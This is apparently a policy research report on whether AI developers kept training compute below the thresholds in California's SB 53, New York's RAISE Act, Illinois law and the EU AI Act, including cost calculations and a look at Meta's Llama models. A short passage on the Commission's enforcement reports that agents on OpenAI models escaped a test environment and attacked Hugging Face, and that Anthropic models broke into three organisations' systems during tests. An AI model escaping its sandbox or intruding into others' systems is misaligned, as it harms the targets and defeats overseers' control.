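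Most large developers opposed the bill. In June 2024 Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained to Wiener that it placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta published its models' weights for anyone to download, so it had particular reason to fear being held responsible for what others did with them. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). More than 130 startup founders and the investment firm Y Combinator warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

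OpenAI (2024) came closest to predicting relocation. In an August letter to Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning of a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Kwon did not write that OpenAI would leave, train a smaller model or withhold one, and he did not object to the 10^26 figure. He praised Executive Order 14110, which had introduced that figure, and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead of the states.

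In her own letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren did cite a precedent, Meta's recent decision not to release advanced multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) in Europe. This example supports a prediction that companies might withhold models from California. It gives no reason to expect them to train smaller ones, since Meta was developing the withheld models anyway.

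Leaving California would not have helped developers much either. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener told OpenAI that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. To avoid the bill, a developer would have had to give up its customers in California as well as its offices there. A developer's training chips can also be far from its offices. xAI, for example, put its largest data centre in Memphis.

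The only report of a company changing its plans concerns office space. NDTV's *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation* cites an unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's property plans, who claimed the company had paused talks about expanding in San Francisco because of uncertainty over state regulation. Hoodline (2025) reports that OpenAI added 315,000 square feet in the city in 2024, though it may have agreed to that before the pause. By 2025 it had nearly 800,000 square feet there and denied having considered leaving California. If the pause happened as described, it was short or did not matter much, and it had no obvious connection with any training run.

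Anthropic, another San Francisco company, took a different view of the costs. It wrote to an Assembly committee in July that it did not support the bill as it stood, mainly because the state could sue over the quality of a safety protocol before any harm had occurred. But Anthropic (2024) had by then applied its own safety policy to two product launches, and called this "a reasonable burden" for any company able to train a covered model. It said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic, had similar policies.

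Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on the same day that Kwon wrote to Wiener, after the legislature had adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. Anthropic (2024) now expected compliance to be feasible and thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Anthropic stood to gain, since the bill would have forced rivals without a safety policy to adopt one. Still, it expected to pay the costs of complying itself, and it had more direct experience of them than the startup founders, most of whom would never train a model of that size.

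Newsom's veto in September 2024 left the warnings that companies would leave California untested. Companies that stayed after the veto did not face the law, so their staying does not show that the warnings were wrong. The warnings may have been a bluff, or they may have helped prevent departures by helping to stop the bill.

### How the compute and revenue tests combine

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after SB 1047 failed. The new law omits SB 1047's conditions on starting a training run and its fines that grow with the model, so developers' continued work in California under SB 53 is weak evidence of what they would have done under SB 1047.

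A company has duties under SB 53 only if it has trained, or is training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The Act calls such a company a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. Including affiliates prevents a big company from avoiding those duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

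The definition of a frontier developer also settles when coverage begins, which Order 14110 had left unclear. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold, so the law can apply before the training run reaches 10^26 operations.

The compute counted toward the threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 to teach it to reason would pass the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, though neither stage would do so alone. The count also carries over between versions, so a company that keeps improving the same base model could pass 10^26 after several updates without planning a run of that size. To stay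 below the threshold, it would eventually have to replace the base model with a newly trained one.

SB 1047's definition did not specify whether later training stages counted toward the 10^26 threshold. Its separate fine-tuning test did not resolve this for a base model below the threshold, because the test applied only when a developer fine-tuned a model that was already covered. As reinforcement learning took up more of the total compute, developers would have had more to gain from reading the definition to exclude later stages. SB 53 rules out that reading by naming those stages in its definition.

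New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than California's law and moved towards it. The version the legislature passed had two tests for a frontier model: more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the first signed version also covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, which is far less than 10^26 operations would cost.

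MultiState reports that New York's final law follows California's definition of covered models, and California's law has no distillation clause. New York therefore seems to have dropped the only provision in these laws aimed directly at a developer that trains a very large model privately and sells a smaller one distilled from it. Training the large model would still make the company a frontier developer, but the smaller model would not need its own transparency report.

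New York's change from a spending test to a revenue test also matters for training decisions. Under the first version, a company could have avoided the heavier duties by keeping its total spending on frontier training below $100 million. A developer can't get its revenue below $500 million by training differently, so 10^26 is now the only threshold in the law that it can stay under by changing its training plans. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers.

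Illinois uses the same two figures in SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized", which suggests that Illinois also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers must comply with the framework duties from January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect. Their annual audits begin then or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

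Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes a de facto national standard. The second description fits the threshold better. The states differ over audits and deadlines, but none of the three laws covers a developer that stays below 10^26. If a developer passes that threshold and sells nationwide, all three apply as each takes effect, even if it moves the training run from California to Texas.

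### Which developers accept that they are covered

SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, including developers who finished training one before the law existed. If Epoch's estimates are right, OpenAI qualified as a frontier developer by training GPT-4.5 and xAI by training Grok 3, so the law's duties applied to both from the day it took effect, 1 January 2026. Both would remain covered even if they trained only smaller models from now on.

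SB 53 is unlikely to be the reason OpenAI kept GPT-5 below 10^26. It was still a bill when the company released the model, and GPT-4.5 had already brought OpenAI within its definition of a frontier developer. A smaller GPT-5 could at most have spared OpenAI the transparency report on that one model, and SB 53 accepts a system card, the technical description that many developers already publish with a new model, in place of a separate report. The whistleblower protections cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, so a smaller GPT-5 would not have avoided them.

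A published safety framework shows that a company accepts coverage under SB 53 only if the framework names the Act or the company gives the Act as its reason for publishing. The policies that Anthropic listed in 2024 were older than SB 53, and at a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies had promised to publish such policies. The legislature recorded in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. The same condition applies to transparency reports, because a developer can issue a system card without conceding that the model is above the 10^26 threshold.

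SB 53 also does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used, which is odd because the law depends on that number. If a company decided that its model had used 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, outsiders could dispute the figure only with estimates. Anthropic reportedly described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as below the 10^26 class, but it did so seven months before SB 53 became law, so it was not claiming to be exempt from it.

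The public might also not learn of a dispute with the state for some time. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, and incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027. California's Department of Technology must also advise by then on whether to change the definitions, and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

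New York and Illinois will provide clearer evidence than California. New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement, and Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, lists a similar filing in Illinois. Both duties begin on 1 January 2027. By filing, a company will tell the state that it is a large frontier developer, which means it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

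Some developers have tried to reduce the paperwork by lobbying. In 2024 Anthropic asked for 15 days to report a safety incident instead of SB 1047's 72 hours, and SB 53 allows 15 days. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to let developers meet state requirements through federal and international ones (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). SB 53, which Newsom signed the next month, contains a narrow version of this idea. It lets a state office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Both requests would make compliance easier, which matters most to companies that expect the law to cover them.

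### What a developer would save by staying below 10^26

The savings from staying below the threshold depend on the company's revenue. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has only the lighter duties, mainly a short report on each new model. California's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company does not face them if it breaks the publication rules. It could still have to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins a whistleblower case. Such a company would have no good reason to weaken its best model to avoid these duties.

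A large developer could avoid more work by staying under the threshold, including the framework, the quarterly summaries of internal risk and, from 2028, the Illinois audits. But developers were already doing much of that work. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into duties the state can enforce. Amendments to New York's RAISE Act also cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent, from $10 million to $1 million and, for repeat violations, from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

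Capping a training run below the threshold saves money on compute as well as compliance. A company that plans carefully trains until another dollar of compute would add only about a dollar of value. It therefore loses little by cutting the last few operations, but each further cut of the same size loses more than the one before.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the loss grows. Assume that every doubling of compute adds the same commercial value, that 10^26 operations cost Clark's $104 million, and that the company had chosen the most profitable size for its run. Let r be the planned compute divided by 10^26. By stopping at 10^26, the company saves 104 × (r − 1) million dollars in compute and gives up 104 × r × ln r million dollars in value. Its net loss is the difference:

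net loss = $104 million × (r ln r − r + 1)

| Planned run | Compute cost | Net loss from stopping at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | $114 million | $0.5 million |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | $156 million | $11 million |
| 3 × 10^26 (about GPT-4.5) | $312 million | $135 million |
| 5 × 10^26 (about Grok 4) | $520 million | $421 million |

If coverage by all three laws cost a company $10 million over the life of a model, the company would gain by capping a planned run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations at the threshold, but not one of 1.5 × 10^26 or more. These assumptions are crude, and a company racing its rivals may value extra capability far more than they imply, which would narrow the range of runs worth capping. But the calculation suggests that avoidance could happen only at a large company that has no earlier model above the threshold and is planning a run that just passes it.

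Few companies fit that description for long. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, as it has for the leading models, its planned runs go from 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26 operations in less than four months. Anthropic may have been in this position in 2025, since Epoch's speculative range for Claude Opus 4's training compute spans the threshold. Anthropic also told Newsom that it would probably find compliance with SB 1047 feasible, and that bill had much heavier duties than SB 53.

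### The federal order of June 2026

The voluntary federal scheme under President Trump's Order 14409, which gives officials early access to some models, has no compute threshold. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, explain that agencies instead had 60 days to develop a classified set of benchmarks for measuring a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models score highly enough to be "covered frontier models".

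Under this test, a small model with exceptional hacking skills could be covered while a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations is not. Training with less compute would not reliably prevent designation, and because the benchmarks are classified, a developer could not easily calculate in advance how much less to use. A developer that wanted to avoid designation would do better to leave hacking material out of the training data or train the model to refuse such work, and neither change to training would show up in a FLOP total.

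Developers have little reason to go to that trouble, because they can decline to take part. Levi and colleagues think a company that declines may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Some developers may therefore want their models to qualify.

The state thresholds still apply, but the federal government could remove them. WilmerHale notes that a December 2025 executive order sought to counter state regulation of AI, and that the administration sent Congress recommendations for a single federal approach in March 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A developer opposed to the 10^26 threshold can lobby for such a law while continuing to train models of any size.

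## OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the EU threshold of 10^25

Developers have more reason to stay below the EU threshold than below the American ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic both trained models estimated at several times 10^25 FLOP after the AI Act became law. OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably also used that much compute, five days after the duties attached to the threshold took effect. There is less evidence about Google, though nothing suggests that it went back below the threshold.

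### What crossing the threshold requires

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a model belongs to the systemic-risk class. Under them, according to the law firm Steptoe, a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before starting a large run and notify the Commission if the estimate passes 10^25.

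The two-week notification period in the European Commission's *Article 52* can therefore start before the training run does. If a developer knows one to three weeks before final pre-training begins that the model will cross the threshold, as Erben and colleagues suggest, the deadline falls between a week before the run starts and a week after. The Commission should then hear about a model months before its release, while the developer can still change the run. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model once it learns of it.

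A provider that disputes the classification when it notifies the Commission has to base its argument on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider's duties still apply. A company that had used 2 × 10^25 operations inefficiently could perhaps avoid the classification without reducing its training compute, by showing that its model was far behind the best ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could hardly argue this about flagship models that they advertise as among the most capable in the world.

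The provider must then evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the machines it runs on. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission endorsed on 1 August 2025, specifies documents for carrying out these duties. Steptoe lists a company-wide safety and security framework and a separate report on each model, which the developer must complete before the model goes on the market. The developer submits both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

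This procedure could produce unusually good evidence of capping. If a developer notified the Commission of a planned run of 2 × 10^25 operations and then stopped at 9 × 10^24, the Commission would have a dated record of the larger plan. A developer that planned the smaller run from the start would leave no such record, because it would have nothing to notify.

### The dates and the fines

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Some press reports did not distinguish between these dates. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), for example, said companies had until August 2026 to comply. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says providers already had to comply during the intervening year, and Steptoe warned its clients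 that the AI Office would probably consider how hard providers had tried to comply in that year.

For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, the Act applies only from 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. That is far more than the $3 million maximum in New York, and about thirty times Clark's estimate of $10.4 million for the compute in a 10^25 run. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer can avoid these penalties by complying, so when it plans a run it has to weigh the cost of compliance, which is much smaller than the maximum fine, against the capability it would lose by training with less compute.

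### Why moving the run achieves nothing

As under the American state laws, a developer cannot avoid these duties by moving its training run. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines placing a model on the market as first making it available in the Union, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an application. The definition covers companies established outside the EU and does not depend on where the chips are located. The Act therefore covers a model trained in Texas and sold in Germany. It apparently does not cover a model that is never offered or used in the Union, even if it was trained in Germany.

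OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are American companies with American data centres, so they had little training in Europe to move. To escape the Act, they would have had to give up their European customers, as Meta did for some of its models, but all three kept selling in Europe.

Keeping a model for internal use does not always exempt it from the EU rules. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A developer could still keep a purely experimental model outside this definition, but it would be harder to exclude a large model that it never sold but used to help run a European service.

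### What the three companies trained

OpenAI probably started training GPT-4.5 after the Act came into force, and it used roughly thirty times as much compute as the EU threshold. The low end of Epoch AI's estimated range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute is also above 10^25 FLOP.

The formula used earlier for the American threshold roughly estimates what these companies would have lost by capping training compute at 10^25 operations, priced at $10.4 million.

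| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Multiple of the EU threshold | Net loss from stopping at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 3 × 10^26 | 30 | $760 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.4 | $18 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | About 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 15 | $277 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Perhaps 3 × 10^25 | 3 | $13 million |

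The smaller models are more informative than GPT-4.5, because no plausible compliance cost would have persuaded OpenAI to shrink GPT-4.5 thirtyfold. On this crude arithmetic, a company that expected to spend $20 million on EU compliance for a single model would have gained by keeping GPT-5 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet below the threshold, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did so. They may have expected compliance to cost much less, since both already had safety policies and test teams. They probably also valued the extra capability more highly than the formula implies.

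Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the weaker of the two examples. Anthropic released it before August 2025, so the Act gave the company until August 2027 to make it comply, and developers usually replace a model well before it is two and a half years old. GPT-5 had no such grace period. Its compute estimate is uncertain, but the model would fall below the threshold only if the true figure were less than a third of the estimate.

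GPT-5 also helps to rule out European law as the reason OpenAI reduced its training compute after GPT-4.5. A cut to 3 × 10^25 would not have freed OpenAI from the Act, because the same duties apply there as at 3 × 10^26. To escape them, OpenAI would have had to cut its compute by another two-thirds, to the threshold of 10^25.

The best public evidence about Google concerns Gemini Ultra, which analysts believed had exceeded 10^25. Google announced the model in December 2023, the month EU negotiators reached their agreement, so it had trained the model before the threshold was settled. To avoid the threshold later, Google would have had to train each new flagship with less compute than Gemini Ultra. Better methods might have made that possible, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 suggests, but no estimate or statement indicates that Google tried.

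The companies also haven't published compute totals for the models they trained entirely after August 2025, but their dealings with the Commission provide some indirect evidence. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists reporting serious incidents as a duty only for providers of systemic-risk models. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic file such reports. The two companies therefore seem to accept that they have systemic-risk models. By far the most likely reason is that these models are above 10^25, but the reports don't prove this for any particular model, since the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

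Anthropic offered one of its newer models, Claude Mythos, only to vetted partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. It said it wanted to limit criminal misuse and give cybersecurity teams time to prepare. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that guidance on reducing systemic risk recommends this kind of staged access, so the decision may have helped Anthropic comply with the Act. The restriction limited who could use the model but did not change how it was trained.

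### Releases around 2 August 2025

A developer with a nearly finished model in July 2025 had a reason to place it on the EU market before 2 August. The duties would then not apply to that model for two years, whereas they applied immediately to models placed on the market from that date.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late for the two-year grace period. The deadline probably mattered little to OpenAI, since a company that cared much about it would surely have tried to launch a week earlier, at least in Europe. OpenAI may instead have tried and found that the model wasn't ready. There is also no sign that it delayed the release for legal reasons. Waiting a few days past the deadline would have gained it nothing, except perhaps a little more time to finish its documents.

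The other launches around that time are harder to interpret. Google released Deep Think, a slower reasoning mode for its Gemini 2.5 model, on 1 August, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had been on sale since June. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released on 5 August, was an update to a model already on the market. xAI's Grok 4, released in July, qualified for the grace period, but xAI already had enough commercial reason to release its largest model as soon as it could.

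A rushed launch would have changed the amount of training only if the developer had cut the run short to meet the date. GPT-5 was the most likely candidate for this, but OpenAI released it after the date.

### The Code of Practice and the first requests

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the Code of Practice, as did Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral, while Meta refused (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's company, which Soares calls X, signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers only systemic-risk models, so a company planning to keep its models out of that class would have had little reason to sign it.

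Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary and doesn't prove compliance. Steptoe expects the Commission to trust signatories more, which would make the duties somewhat easier to meet. Signing suggests that the two companies expected the law to apply to them, as does their lobbying over reporting rules in California.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect soon after two serious incidents. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to the Financial Express article *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

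In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, in two sets, according to Mondaq. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about safety and security, testing by independent outside experts, and how they monitor models already on the market. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and covered those summaries and copyright. A company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its turnover.

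The Commission did not name the recipients when it confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, published by cash, later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, this time about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had the companies' reports but no overall picture, and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press.

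None of these accounts mentions the Commission asking about training compute. It asked how the companies test and control their models, and seems to have assumed that the duties apply. A developer worried about such questions would do better to improve its test environments than to use less training compute, because the Commission would presumably be just as interested in a smaller model that broke into another company's systems.

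Enforcement is at an early stage. According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its compliance team. The Commission had proposed adding 38 people. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow. So OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have planned nearly all their models so far without seeing the Commission penalise anyone under these rules. A first large fine might change their estimate of what crossing the threshold costs.

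### The missing list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline. As of early November 2026, fifteen months after the duties began, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or a count of notifications. In August it published a list of more than 180 signatories to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

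A list of models would be useful even without compute totals. If a company's earlier flagships were on it and a new one was missing, outsiders would know to ask why. They could learn more from regular counts of notifications, because a developer has to notify the Commission when it plans to cross the threshold. If a notified model never reached the list, the developer might have cut the run short, but the explanation might equally be a failed run, a cancelled product or a successful rebuttal. For now, only the Commission and the companies can check which.

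### Attempts to raise the threshold

On 23 June 2025, Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, sent Germany's federal economics ministry a paper calling for the EU to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, ideally before 2 August 2025. The paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, is in the German parliament's lobby register. It names no author, but the register's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) lists the company as the sender.

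Microsoft suggested compute thresholds in 2023, and the paper still accepts compute as an imperfect proxy for capability. But it objects that the 10^25 threshold covers less capable models than legislators intended. It also asks the Commission to let companies use capability tests instead, and to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. If the estimate of GPT-5's compute is right, a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted that model from the presumption, but not GPT-4.5.

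A rule then under discussion would have counted the compute for a base model together with the compute for another company's later modifications. Microsoft warned that this could create "perverse incentives, such as avoiding minor safety modifications to stay below" the threshold. A model that had used 9.9 × 10^24 operations, for instance, would have reached the threshold after another 10^23, and a developer might have spent those on something other than safety. This is plausible for a model that close to the threshold, but Microsoft was arguing for a change in the rules and gave no example of a company that had done this or planned to.

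The submission is good evidence that Microsoft thought the duties burdensome enough to lobby against, but poor evidence about their effect on training, partly because Microsoft sent it 40 days before the duties began. By then, developers must have already trained most of their summer releases, including GPT-5. Raising the threshold then would have spared developers the paperwork for those models without changing the models themselves.

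Like Microsoft, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26. Their study was one of six that the Commission's research service had commissioned to help it classify models, according to the Joint Research Centre's *New JRC collection* (2025). The German government also proposed revising the criteria for systemic risk, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. Microsoft had lobbied a German ministry, but that is not enough to show that its paper led to the proposal.

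The Commission is legally required to update the threshold when technology makes this necessary. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in 2025 that the figure "should be adjusted over time" and that benchmarks should supplement it, as Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reports. One reason he gave was that many models were probably above the threshold already, which favours raising it. The other was that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach leading capabilities with less compute, which favours lowering it.

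The threshold still appears to be 10^25. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems and banned some systems that generate sexual content, but Help Net Security's summary mentions no change to the compute threshold. Developers planning models in 2025 could not have known whether the threshold would change. If they expected the Commission to raise it to 10^26, they had less reason to shrink a run of 2 or 3 × 10^25 to stay under it, since the model might soon have left the class anyway. They also could not have relied on a cap just below 10^25 to keep a model out if they expected the Commission to lower the threshold.

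## Meta: Llama 3.1 above the EU threshold, Llama 4 below it

Meta has published more about its training runs than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and its figures put its models on both sides of the EU threshold. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above 10^25 FLOP, to users in Europe and elsewhere. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models that are well below the threshold. Meta had trained both partly with the help of Behemoth, a much larger model that was above the threshold and was never released. A developer that wanted the benefits of a large training run without the EU's duties might do the same, so Meta's reason for withholding Behemoth matters.

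### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. Meta's Llama team reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that pre-training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost fifty times as much as the largest Llama 2 model. The model is dense, which means that it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives the same total:

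6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta may have used this formula itself, so the match mainly confirms that its published numbers are consistent.

The paper is dated 23 July 2024, after the EU had adopted the AI Act and nine days before the Act came into force. The training data contain knowledge up to the end of 2023, so Meta must have done much of the training after EU negotiators agreed on the threshold that December. Meta could still have stayed under the threshold by stopping the run after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through, or by training a smaller model. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, 10^25 FLOP is enough for about 208 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens. Meta did neither, and reported training compute of nearly four times the threshold.

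The Llama team says it based the model's size on the training budget, for which scaling laws predicted an optimum of roughly 405 billion parameters. It chose a dense design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable, although a mixture of experts with the same number of parameters would have needed much less training compute.

With Llama 3.1, Meta was also already using a model above the EU threshold, the 405B, to improve the smaller models in the family during post-training, and it released them all. The 70-billion-parameter version took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, if Meta trained it on the full set of about 15 trillion tokens.

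### Calculating Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces, lists 17 billion active parameters for each model. Scout has 109 billion parameters in total and Maverick has 400 billion. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a survey of the models' documentation, give the same token counts as the card, but both took them from Meta.

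| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of EU threshold | Licensed to EU companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 17 billion | About 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 41% | No |
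| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 17 billion | About 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% | No |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Never | 288 billion | More than 30 trillion | About 5.2 × 10^25 | 520% | – |

The card also gives chip time, so the totals can be checked with the hardware formula. Scout took 5.0 million H100-hours and Maverick 2.38 million. If the totals in the table are right, the chips ran at about 23 per cent of their 16-bit peak for Scout and 26 per cent for Maverick, towards the low end of the usual range. Meta reports a faster rate for Behemoth, 390 trillion operations a second per chip. At that rate, Scout would have used 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP and Maverick 3.3 × 10^24, both still below the threshold.

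Behemoth's total is less certain. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) lists 288 billion active parameters out of nearly two trillion and more than 30 trillion tokens of training data for Llama 4 overall, but does not state how many of those tokens Behemoth processed. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (*Meta Superintelligence*, 2025) believe that Behemoth needed far more data than Llama 3.1 405B, apparently three to four times as much. That would be 45 to 60 trillion tokens and 7.8 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. At the very top of that range, Behemoth would have passed the American threshold.

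Behemoth was above the EU threshold by any of these figures, since it would have reached 10^25 FLOP after only 5.8 trillion tokens. Meta trained it on about 32,000 chips, which would take just over nine days to perform that much computation at the reported speed.

A commenter in the online discussion *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, who also put Behemoth at 5 × 10^25, thought Meta should by then have been using at least 100,000 chips. Unused chips could be a sign that Meta was capping its training compute, but a cap at 10^25 would have ended this run in its second week. A cap at 10^26 is also unlikely. Meta's own data figure implies that Behemoth used about half that much compute, and a company training up to a cap would have little reason to stop there. Patel and colleagues' figure puts Behemoth close to 10^26 or just past it.

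### Whether Behemoth was a way around the threshold

Meta credits distillation from Behemoth for the quality of Scout and Maverick. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information than the correct token alone. The teacher has to process the text to produce these probabilities.

That processing takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 5.8 × 10^11 per token for Behemoth, compared with 1.0 × 10^11 per token for Maverick's own training. If Behemoth had processed all of Maverick's 22 trillion tokens just for this purpose, it would have used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone exceeds the EU threshold.

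Meta avoided most of this compute through codistillation, which reused the predictions Behemoth made during its own training as targets for Maverick. Meta writes that this covered most of the student models' data and that it ran Behemoth separately only on additional data. If the additional data made up just under half of Maverick's tokens, the separate runs took at most 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total with Maverick's own training to about 8.6 × 10^24. Maverick would therefore stay below the threshold even if the EU counted those runs, but not if it also counted Behemoth's training.

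So Meta relied heavily on a large model to train smaller ones, and released only the smaller ones. But it seems to have intended to release the large one too. *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (Babu, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had internally scheduled the release for April 2025, then June, and then autumn or later. According to the report, engineers were struggling to improve the model, and some staff doubted that it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release. Meta had never publicly committed to a date (Nusca, 2025, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*).

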